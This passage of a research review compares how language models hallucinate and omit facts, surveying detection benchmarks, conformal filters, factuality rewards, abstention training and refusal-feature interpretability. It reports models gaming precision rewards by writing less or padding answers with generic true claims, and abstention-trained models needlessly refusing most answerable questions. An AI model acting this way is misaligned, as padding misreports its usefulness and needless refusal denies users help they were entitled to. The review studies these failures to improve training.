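Those summaries may have contained errors besides the planted ones. The transcripts and summaries came from ACI-Bench, a public collection. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, later audited 45 of its clinician-written notes and found material discrepancies in all of them, about seven per note. Many were probably omissions, but some may have been unsupported claims. A checker that correctly flagged such a claim would have scored lower on the test.

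The same doubt about planted errors applies to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.2%. Despite the title of their paper, Kadotani and colleagues told the model to write the false sentences. When they blanked out the false detail and had the model fill it in, it chose the same detail only 3% of the time, compared with the 0.8% expected by chance. This is weak evidence that the model would make these errors without being told to.

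### Confident errors and admitted uncertainty

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should count only confident errors as hallucinations. The answer "I'm not sure, but it may be 10 mg" gives the reader a reason to check, which "10 mg" alone does not.

An audit of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five leading conferences, found that only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and only 23% distinguished detecting hallucinations from estimating uncertainty. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

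Kim and colleagues also divide confident errors into two types by rephrasing the question. They use up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions and different randomness settings. If any version gets the right answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion". If no version does and none of the answers expresses doubt, they call it a "confabulation". The term "semantic illusion" comes from a question psychologists ask, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many people answer "two", although they know it was Noah's ark.

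Research on semantic entropy uses "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense, for a wrong answer that changes from one try to the next. Kim and colleagues would call such an error a semantic illusion if the model answered correctly on any try.

The rephrasing test takes little compute, and about ten paraphrases usually give the same label as 30. But a lucky guess can count as knowledge. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing the answer on each try, it has a 40% chance of getting it right at least once in ten independent tries.

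Kim and colleagues then re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, using short factual questions and two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Seven of the methods detect errors by estimating uncertainty. The table breaks down the wrong answers by type and shows how many of each type those seven methods missed on average.

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
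|---|---|---|---|
| **Instructions ask only for an answer** | | | |
| Share of wrong answers | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Missed by the checkers | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| **One instruction also allows "I don't know"** | | | |
| Share of wrong answers | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Missed by the checkers | 50% | 36% | 31% |

The checkers flagged expressed uncertainty more often than either type of hallucination. A method can therefore get a good detection score by flagging answers that already warn the reader. When the model was allowed to say "I don't know", it expressed uncertainty in most of the cases where it had previously confabulated. The few confabulations that remained showed no sign of doubt, and the checkers missed half of them.

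The seven methods varied so much that differences of a few points mean little. Kim and colleagues may also have counted some flags as mistakes that were correct by their own definition. They label a question as expressed uncertainty if the model never answers it correctly and expresses doubt in response to at least one version of it. But the checkers worked from the original question, which the model may have answered wrongly and with confidence.

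Their results suggest that different errors are best detected with different kinds of evidence. Checkers that looked for doubt in the model's words were best at finding expressed uncertainty and worst at finding confabulations. Among the uncertainty methods, those that used the model's internal activity were best at finding confabulations. This makes sense because a model that never varies or hedges its answer leaves no sign of doubt in the text.

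Under the proposed definition, a developer could eliminate hallucinations by adding "I'm not sure" to every answer. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting the three categories separately, which would reveal this tactic.

### Why omissions are harder to find

When a note omits a fact, it has no claim about that fact for a checker to start from and no source link for a doctor to follow. To find the omission, the checker has to go through the source, decide which facts belong in the note, and search the note for each one.

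A summary may rightly leave out most of its source. Fox and colleagues tested a simple checker that listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged any note that didn't fully cover all of them. It flagged 99.0% of the notes with a planted omission, but also 98.7% of the sound notes.

The checker therefore has to judge how much each detail matters, and models disagree about this. When two models graded the importance of each detail, their agreement was barely better than chance (0.18, where 1 is perfect). A different pair of models, given written criteria, had an agreement of 0.66.

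About a third of the facts in Fox and colleagues' notes appeared in more than one place. If a note mentions an examination finding in the diagnosis but not in the examination section, where the next doctor will look for it, a search of the whole note will still find it.

### Can models notice a gap?

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find omissions without having to judge which ones are important. Models receive an original text and a copy with about 10% of its lines missing, and must list the missing lines. The texts are poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. A program could do this perfectly by comparing the two versions line by line.

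The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71%, and GPT-4o had 42%. Fu and colleagues then inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems and code and asked three of the models to find those instead. Those three models scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86% on the code.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism these models use to link words. The model gives each word in its input a "key" and finds relevant words by matching against those keys. A line missing from the edited copy has no keys there to match. When the researchers marked each place where a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average. That fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also showed the model where to look. Besides, the missing line does have keys in the original, so a model that worked through the original line by line could find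 it.

Newer models do much better on part of this test. According to *Croissant Tasks* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 scored almost 99% on the poems and 100% on the numbers. On the code, it scored 23% in one re-implementation of the test and 45% in another, so the set-up seems to matter at least as much as the model for code.

Models still often fail to detect missing parts in pictures. Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, edited 452 photographs to remove one essential part of an object, such as the handlebar of a bicycle, and asked nine models released in 2026 whether the part was visible. On the edited photographs, the models' accuracy ranged from 40% (MiMo v2.6 Pro) to 70% (Gemini 3.8 Flash), with GPT-6.1 Sol at 47% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 54%. People were right 98% of the time. The models made few mistakes on the unedited photographs, so they could recognise the parts.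 Their wrong answers on the edited photographs probably described what such an object normally has.

In a further experiment, Luo and colleagues told the models that a detector had not found the part. This helped, but each model still made between 44% and 85% of its original errors. They also trained a probe on the internal activity of a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and it distinguished edited from original photographs better than the model's answers did. The model's internal activity may therefore encode that a part is missing even when its answers don't report it, although the probe may have picked up traces of the editing instead.

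### Finding omissions in medical notes

A tool that checks medical notes can't compare them with the consultation line by line, because a note rewords and condenses what was said. Fox and colleagues built a test for such tools from transcripts and matching notes. They made sure that each note contained the main facts in its transcript, then created copies, each with one fact removed or one false statement added. They gave the notes to eight designs of judge, which differed in what they had to check, whether they gave a verdict or a score, and how often they were asked.

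With an added or altered statement, the judges ranked the faulty copy below the sound one in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. With a missing fact, they did so in 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance. In practice a judge sees only one note and has to decide whether to flag it:

| Checker | Notes with an omission flagged | Sound notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that gives a score (the best of the eight at ranking pairs) | 8.3% | 6.5% |
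| Judge that votes yes or no eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Separate steps: list the facts, then check each one | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| The same procedure in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Asking the judges to look for missing information mostly made them flag more notes of both kinds. The changes in the last two rows helped. In the version with separate steps, a model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second step removes duplicates and grades each fact's importance. The checker then looks for each fact in the note and flags the note if a critical one is absent. This replaces the question "is anything missing?" with specific questions such as "does the note record the allergy?"

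Flagging notes for individual missing facts caught more omissions than flagging them for low overall coverage. One missing fact out of 38 barely changes the total, so notes with an omission still covered 92.9% of the listed facts on average, compared with 95.3% for sound notes. In one set of notes, a threshold on coverage caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% with the same number of false alarms. Extending the rule to less important facts raised detection to 59% on the full test but flagged 36% of the sound notes. If a model then added every flagged fact, its notes would get longer and the important facts would be harder to find.

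The single prompt costs about a tenth as much as the separate steps and catches more omissions, including 59% of critical ones, but it gives only a score. The separate steps identify the missing fact, so a doctor knows what to look for. When the omitted fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, the single prompt caught only 7% of omissions and the separate steps caught none.

The rates may not carry over to real notes. The companion study, *One note in three* (2026), audited notes by three commercial AI scribes. The single prompt's rule, which was to flag any score below 10, would have flagged 44% of the notes in which the audit found no errors, so Fox and colleagues had to set a new threshold. They run a judge commercially, but they found that it ranked only 52% of the pairs with omissions correctly, compared with 89% of those with added or altered statements.

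Oukelmoun and colleagues report much better results with a simpler checker, EmbedKDECheck, which runs on an ordinary computer. It represents each word as a point, with words of similar meaning close together. A word from the report that lies far from the summary's words suggests an omission. If the report says that the patient had a hepatectomy and no infection, and the summary says only that she had surgery, "hepatectomy" and "infection" lie far from the summary's words. The farthest word determines the summary's score.

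One test of EmbedKDECheck used French medical summaries. GPT-4 wrote 674 variants of 50 fictional reports based on real ones, and summarised each variant twice, once from the full text and once after a program had deleted about half of its sentences. EmbedKDECheck caught 88% of the summaries with omissions, and 93% of its flags were right. ChainPoll, which used GPT-4 as a judge, caught 99%, but only 68% of its flags were right.

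The gap between 88% and the rates in the table probably has more to do with the tests than with the checkers. A summary that has lost half of its source is much easier to recognise than a note that lacks one allergy. A method that compares single words would probably miss a dropped "not", or fail to notice that the 5 mg dose is missing if the note says 10 mg. Most real notes omit something, so a checker that reports omissions in a note is of little use unless it also identifies the right ones.

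Two newer methods start from the source. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) replaces one fact in the source, for example by changing the dose in the doctor's letter from 5 mg to 20 mg, and measures how much this lowers the probability a model assigns to the unchanged summary. A large drop suggests that the summary covers the fact. This avoids searching for a gap, but someone still has to choose the fact to test.

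*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and Seddighzadeh, 2026) trains a model on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common. The model predicts which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would include and flags those that a new summary doesn't cover. In a blinded review of 25 hospital stays, at least one of two doctors confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary from this model, compared with 3.3 from a checker built from large language models. These counts don't show how many flags the doctors rejected. The model may also miss important facts that clinicians habitually leave out, because it learned from their summaries.

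## Experiments that reduce hallucination, and what they do to omissions

Deleting the sentences that a checker flags removes hallucinations but also creates omissions. Other techniques can also cause omissions, which a study that counts only hallucinations can't detect.

Deleting the wrong dose and the father's stroke from the doctor's note raises its precision from 0.75 to 1 and leaves recall at 0.60. Deleting two true claims as well keeps precision at 1 but lowers recall to 0.40. Anyone who measures only precision will rate the two edits equally.

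Some techniques reduce one error but increase the other. Kalai and colleagues had a model answer twice and decline if its answers disagreed, which reduced hallucinations but increased omissions. A technique can also reduce both errors, as one of Asgari and colleagues' revised prompts for clinical notes did.

### Filtering out the least certain claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, proposed a filter that comes with a guarantee. The user chooses how often an answer should be free of false claims, say 80% of the time, and the filter deletes uncertain claims until it reaches that level. It works like this:

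1. GPT-4 answers a question and splits its answer into claims.
2. It answers the same question five more times. Each claim's score is the number of these extra answers that contain it.
3. People check the claims in a sample of answers. For each answer, the "safe cut-off" is the lowest score at which deleting everything below it leaves no false claim, with the same being true of every higher cut-off.
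4. The safe cut-offs are sorted from low to high. With n checked answers and a permitted failure rate of α, the filter uses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. For a new question, the filter deletes every claim that scores below this cut-off, and GPT-4 joins the rest into a text.

With nine checked answers and a target of 80%, the filter uses the eighth-lowest of their safe cut-offs. A tenth answer's safe cut-off is unknown, but it is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten. In eight cases out of ten, it is no higher than the filter's cut-off, so every claim the filter keeps is true.

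This argument holds even if the scores are bad, though bad scores lead to a high cut-off and a short answer. It requires the new question to come from the same source as the checked ones. The guarantee is also an average, so an 80% target could mean 95% for questions about film stars and 50% for questions about medieval monks. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), Cherian and colleagues extended the method in 2024 so that the guarantee also holds within subgroups of questions.

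Mohri and Hashimoto tested the filter on 50 prompts from each of three collections and checked the claims themselves:

| | Answers with no false claim | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | about 25% → 80% | about half |
| Questions from Google searches | about 75% → 90% | about a quarter |
| Mathematics problems | about 75% → 90% | about a tenth |

The last column includes deleted claims that were false, so it doesn't measure the loss of recall. If half of the claims in a biography are false, a perfect filter deletes that half and keeps every true claim. But even a perfect filter can't raise recall, because it never adds a fact.

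One of the examples shows how a deletion can mislead. Asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people of that name, including an American football player, and added that it couldn't tell which one the user meant. The filtered answer describes only the blues singer Sleepy John Estes. Everything in it may be true, but a user who wanted the football player gets a confident answer about someone else.

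The guarantee also treats an empty answer as a success, since it contains no false claims. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) therefore separates two ways of meeting the target:

share of successes = share of empty answers + share of non-empty answers × share of those that are fully supported

Because empty answers count as successes, a filter meets an 80% target if 60% of answers are empty and half of the others are fully supported, but only 20% of users get a fully supported answer. In tests of systems that search for evidence, stricter targets increased successes and reduced the number of non-empty answers in all six combinations of model and dataset. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) finds that vague answers can score highly too, even when the source contains what the user asked for. It also finds that these filters become unreliable when the questions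 change or the source material includes distracting text.

Later methods try to delete less. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) makes a doubtful claim less specific instead of removing it. "Born in 1848" might become "born in the nineteenth century", which is more useful than no answer if that was the only claim. Deleting one step of a calculation can also leave the next step without a basis, so *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires the remaining claims to fit together as well as to be true.

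*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) shifts the model's probabilities towards whole answers whose claims all look reliable, instead of editing a finished answer. At the same target, the results were considerably more useful than filtered answers, especially where claims depended on one another. The method could in principle reduce omissions too, since a different answer may contain facts that the first one lacked, but the usefulness results don't measure how many facts are missing.

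### Why a reward for precision alone fails

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model writes several answers to a question, a program gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward is precision, a note containing only "The patient is 64" scores higher than the doctor's full note. Training then makes the model write less, because that is much easier than learning more.

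In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2025) found this effect even without reinforcement learning. They had Llama 3.1 8B write ten answers to each question and trained it on the most precise one. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the average number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

Counting supported claims in the reward creates a new problem. In an early experiment, the model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney and then recited a long series of correct facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues therefore used a reward with three parts:

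reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

F is the number of supported claims and T is the number of all claims. W is 1 if a judging model prefers the answer to the original model's answer and 0 if it doesn't. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and relevance count. These are the averages over six sets of prompts:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Judge prefers it to the original |
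|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a large weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

In the second row, a reward for precision alone increased the number of supported claims, which seems to contradict the warning about short answers. The "+ 1" in the formula, F/(T + 1), may explain this. A single true claim earns only 1/2, while the doctor's note earns 6/9, so the formula already favours longer answers.

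The model in the third row has the best precision and makes more supported claims than the original model, but the judge usually preferred the original. The trained model padded its answers with true but general statements. Precision and the number of supported claims can therefore both improve while the answers get worse.

Chen and colleagues chose the fourth row as their main result. Unsupported claims fell by half and supported claims rose by 23%, so both errors seem to have decreased. The evidence on omissions is weaker, because nobody checked whether the extra claims were the ones the answers had lacked. Supported claims rose only from 36.8 to 37.2 on LongFact, but from 7.8 to 20.2 on Factory, a set of especially hard prompts. The study had no human review, and versions of the same checker produced both the reward and the final scores.

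Training with rewards that don't measure factual accuracy can increase both hallucinations and omissions. DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason mainly on mathematics and code, had lower precision than DeepSeek-V3 on the same prompts (44.7% against 55.0%) and made fewer supported claims (27.0 against 30.7).

### Adding recall to the reward

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, from Baidu, rewards a model for including particular facts. Before training, the original model answers each question eight times. A program splits the answers into claims and checks them against Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and trivia, become a checklist. One part of the reward measures how much of the checklist an answer covers and how often it contradicts an item. The other part is a small model's estimate of how truthful all the claims in the answer are, including those that aren't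 on the checklist.

The table gives precision and recall for Qwen2.5-14B on three sets of prompts:

| Precision / recall, % | LongWiki | LongFact | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.5 / 66.1 | 68.5 / 61.4 | 30.2 / 23.9 |
| Checklist reward only | 42.4 / 67.8 | 67.2 / 72.9 | 26.6 / 24.3 |
| Truthfulness reward only | 72.4 / 36.9 | 79.3 / 63.3 | 49.2 / 24.3 |
| Both | 55.2 / 68.1 | 70.4 / 77.6 | 35.0 / 29.6 |

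Each reward on its own mostly reduced one kind of error. The truthfulness reward almost halved recall on LongWiki. On LongFact and Factory, recall stayed about the same, but a judge preferred the original model's answers in 63% and 85% of comparisons, respectively. Training with both rewards raised precision and recall on all three sets. It also raised both for a version of the model already trained for chat, whose recall on LongFact rose from 41.2% to 68.6% and precision from 78.8% to 80.8%.

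The recall figures are recall@K, with a target of 32 or 64 claims, so they share that measure's weaknesses. The checklist contains specific facts, but only ones that the model produced in at least one of its eight attempts. Training can therefore teach the model to state more reliably what it already knows, but it won't supply facts the model never learned. This also suggests that both errors could fall because the original model was omitting facts it knew and asserting things it didn't know.

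Rewarding coverage alone is as easy to exploit as rewarding precision alone, because a long answer can cover everything on a checklist and still be full of poor material. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) therefore uses a weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall as its reward, much like F1. A passage counts towards precision only if it is correct and necessary, so this reward would penalise the lecture on immigration law. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) builds a separate list of required information for each question and rewards the model for covering it.

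*KuaFu* (2026) reports a large reduction in hallucinations with a small increase in omissions. Its model answers questions about long, compressed histories of user activity, and the reward accounts for both fabrications and omissions. On 1,000 questions, the share of answers with fabrications fell from 33.5% to 4.5%, and the share that was fully correct rose from 56.0% to 90.0%. Missed or incomplete answers became slightly more common, while overall completeness stayed at about 91.5%.

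Some studies don't measure whether reducing hallucination increases omissions. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) rewards a medical model for relying on the evidence it retrieves. Compared with training on correct answers alone, this raised the score for factual support from 2.82 to 4.55 and left correctness about the same. But none of the study's five measures covers completeness, so the score may have risen partly because the model left things out.

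### Giving credit for abstention

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on short questions with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. They compared this with a two-level reward that gives −1 for anything except a right answer, which favours guessing, as plain accuracy does.

The table shows right and wrong answers per hundred questions, averaged over four tests. The models answered each question either with retrieved documents or without them.

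| Right / wrong | Before training | Two-level reward | Three-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, from memory | 32.1 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, from memory | 22.7 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 |

With the three-level reward, wrong answers fell by 32 to 49 per hundred questions. Right answers increased only for Llama with documents, so that was the only one of the four cases in which both kinds of error decreased. In the other three, right answers fell by 1 to 4 per hundred.

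Those models declined selectively as well as more often. If Qwen, working from memory, had declined at random until its wrong answers fell from 61.4 to 12.9, its right answers would have fallen in proportion, from 22.7 to about 5. It kept 18.6, so it was fairly good at choosing which questions to decline. However, the two-level reward produced 6 to 10 more right answers per hundred questions than the three-level one, so anyone who cares only about recall would still choose the two-level reward.

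Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining. If declining earns r, a guess pays on average when its chance of being right is greater than (1 + r)/2. These are the results for Llama with documents on CRAG, the test whose questions they used for training:

| Reward for declining | Chance at which a guess pays | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
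| −0.5 | over 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | over 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | over 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

All three trained versions gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the original. Among the three, a higher reward reduced both wrong and right answers, with diminishing returns. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 wrong answers per hundred and 1.1 right ones. Raising it again to 0.5 removed only 3.6 more wrong answers per hundred, along with 6.1 more right ones. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that this reward directly controls the balance between accuracy and hallucination.

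Abstention training can make a model decline most of the questions it could answer, as happened with an older method, R-Tuning. Wei and colleagues asked a model each training question 256 times, and if it never got the answer right, they trained it to reply "I don't know". On a school mathematics test that was not part of the training, the resulting model declined 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%, while the original model had solved 83.0%. The hallucination rate fell from 16.3% to 6.4%, so that figure alone would make the training look like an improvement. The model trained with the three-level reward solved 84.6% and got 12.7% wrong.

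Work from 2026 tries to prevent needless refusals. *KARL* (2026) argues that methods such as TruthRL still decline too often and lose accuracy. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a method for systems that search, declining earns little reward if an earlier version of the model usually answered the question correctly, and more if it usually failed. The reward also falls when the model declines too often overall. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewards a model for explaining what information is missing when it declines. The small model trained this way got better at handling unanswerable questions and still did well on answerable ones.

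### Familiar names and the decision to decline

Rewards affect how often a model declines to answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it declines, and published the results on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that accompany a recognisable concept, such as sport or an apology.

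The researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. It had no information about that name, so it apologised and declined to answer. Without the chat format, the same model completed a sentence about his sport with "Pickleball". In the chat format, a group of "can't answer" features was active by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball".

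This mechanism responds largely to the name, while the question is about a fact, so there are two ways for it to go wrong:

| | The model knows the fact | The model doesn't know the fact |
|---|---|---|
| It recognises the name | right answer | invention |
| It doesn't recognise the name | needless refusal | justified refusal |

When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the familiar-name features, which was enough to suppress the refusal even though the model couldn't name one of his papers. When the researchers strongly suppressed those features, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. That refusal is an omission, since Batson has written papers, but it was needless only if the model had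 learned about one of them.

Other interventions supported this account. Activating the known-answer features made the model invent sports for Batkin, including chess. Suppressing them when the model was asked about Jordan sometimes produced replies such as "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and most effects required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

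Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in two sizes of Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. Some responded to familiar players, films, cities and songs, and others to unfamiliar names such as "Michael Joordan" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". On 100 questions about unfamiliar names, strengthening the unfamiliar-name feature made the smaller Gemma model decline almost every time. The same change also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player, an omission that a test using only unfamiliar names would miss. Strengthening the familiar-name feature made it invent details about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

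Models differ in whether they decline by default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B. It answered 235 correctly and 402 incorrectly. The 147 it declined were all about events after its training data ended, and it always attempted questions about obscure older facts. Kazei found a feature for the opening words of a refusal but none for invention, which suggests that this model answers by default and declines only when something prompts it to. Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly, so Kazei groups it with Claude and Gemma as models that decline by default. He suggests that the default depends on training after pretraining.

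Kazei pushed the internal activity of Qwen3-1.7B towards refusal on 30 questions it had got wrong and 30 it had got right. At a moderately strong setting, 30% of the wrong answers became refusals, but only 57% of the right answers stayed right. Most of the rest became wrong answers, so the push created new hallucinations as well as omissions. Pushing hard in the opposite direction turned 77% of the refusals into wrong answers and very few into right ones, so the model had refused few questions it could have answered correctly.

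### Which techniques reduced both errors

Filters and changes to features have so far, at best, reduced hallucinations by increasing omissions, because neither gives a model new facts. The amount of correct content lost for each error removed varies a great deal. A filter with good scores deletes mostly false claims, while Kazei's push towards refusal damaged more of the right answers than it removed of the wrong ones.

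Rewards that counted both hallucinations and omissions reduced both most clearly. Baidu's combined reward raised precision and recall on every set of prompts, and Meta's reward for precision and relevance halved unsupported claims while adding supported ones. TruthRL reduced both errors when Llama was given documents, where the model could learn to find more answers as well as to decline the rest. For the other three combinations of model and setting, it reduced wrong answers but also lost a few right ones.

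These gains came from models with 7 to 32 billion parameters that initially hallucinated heavily. A better reward would help less with a model that already gives most of the correct information it can and seldom guesses. To reduce both errors further, such a model would need new knowledge, better documents or more accurate estimates of which of its answers are right.
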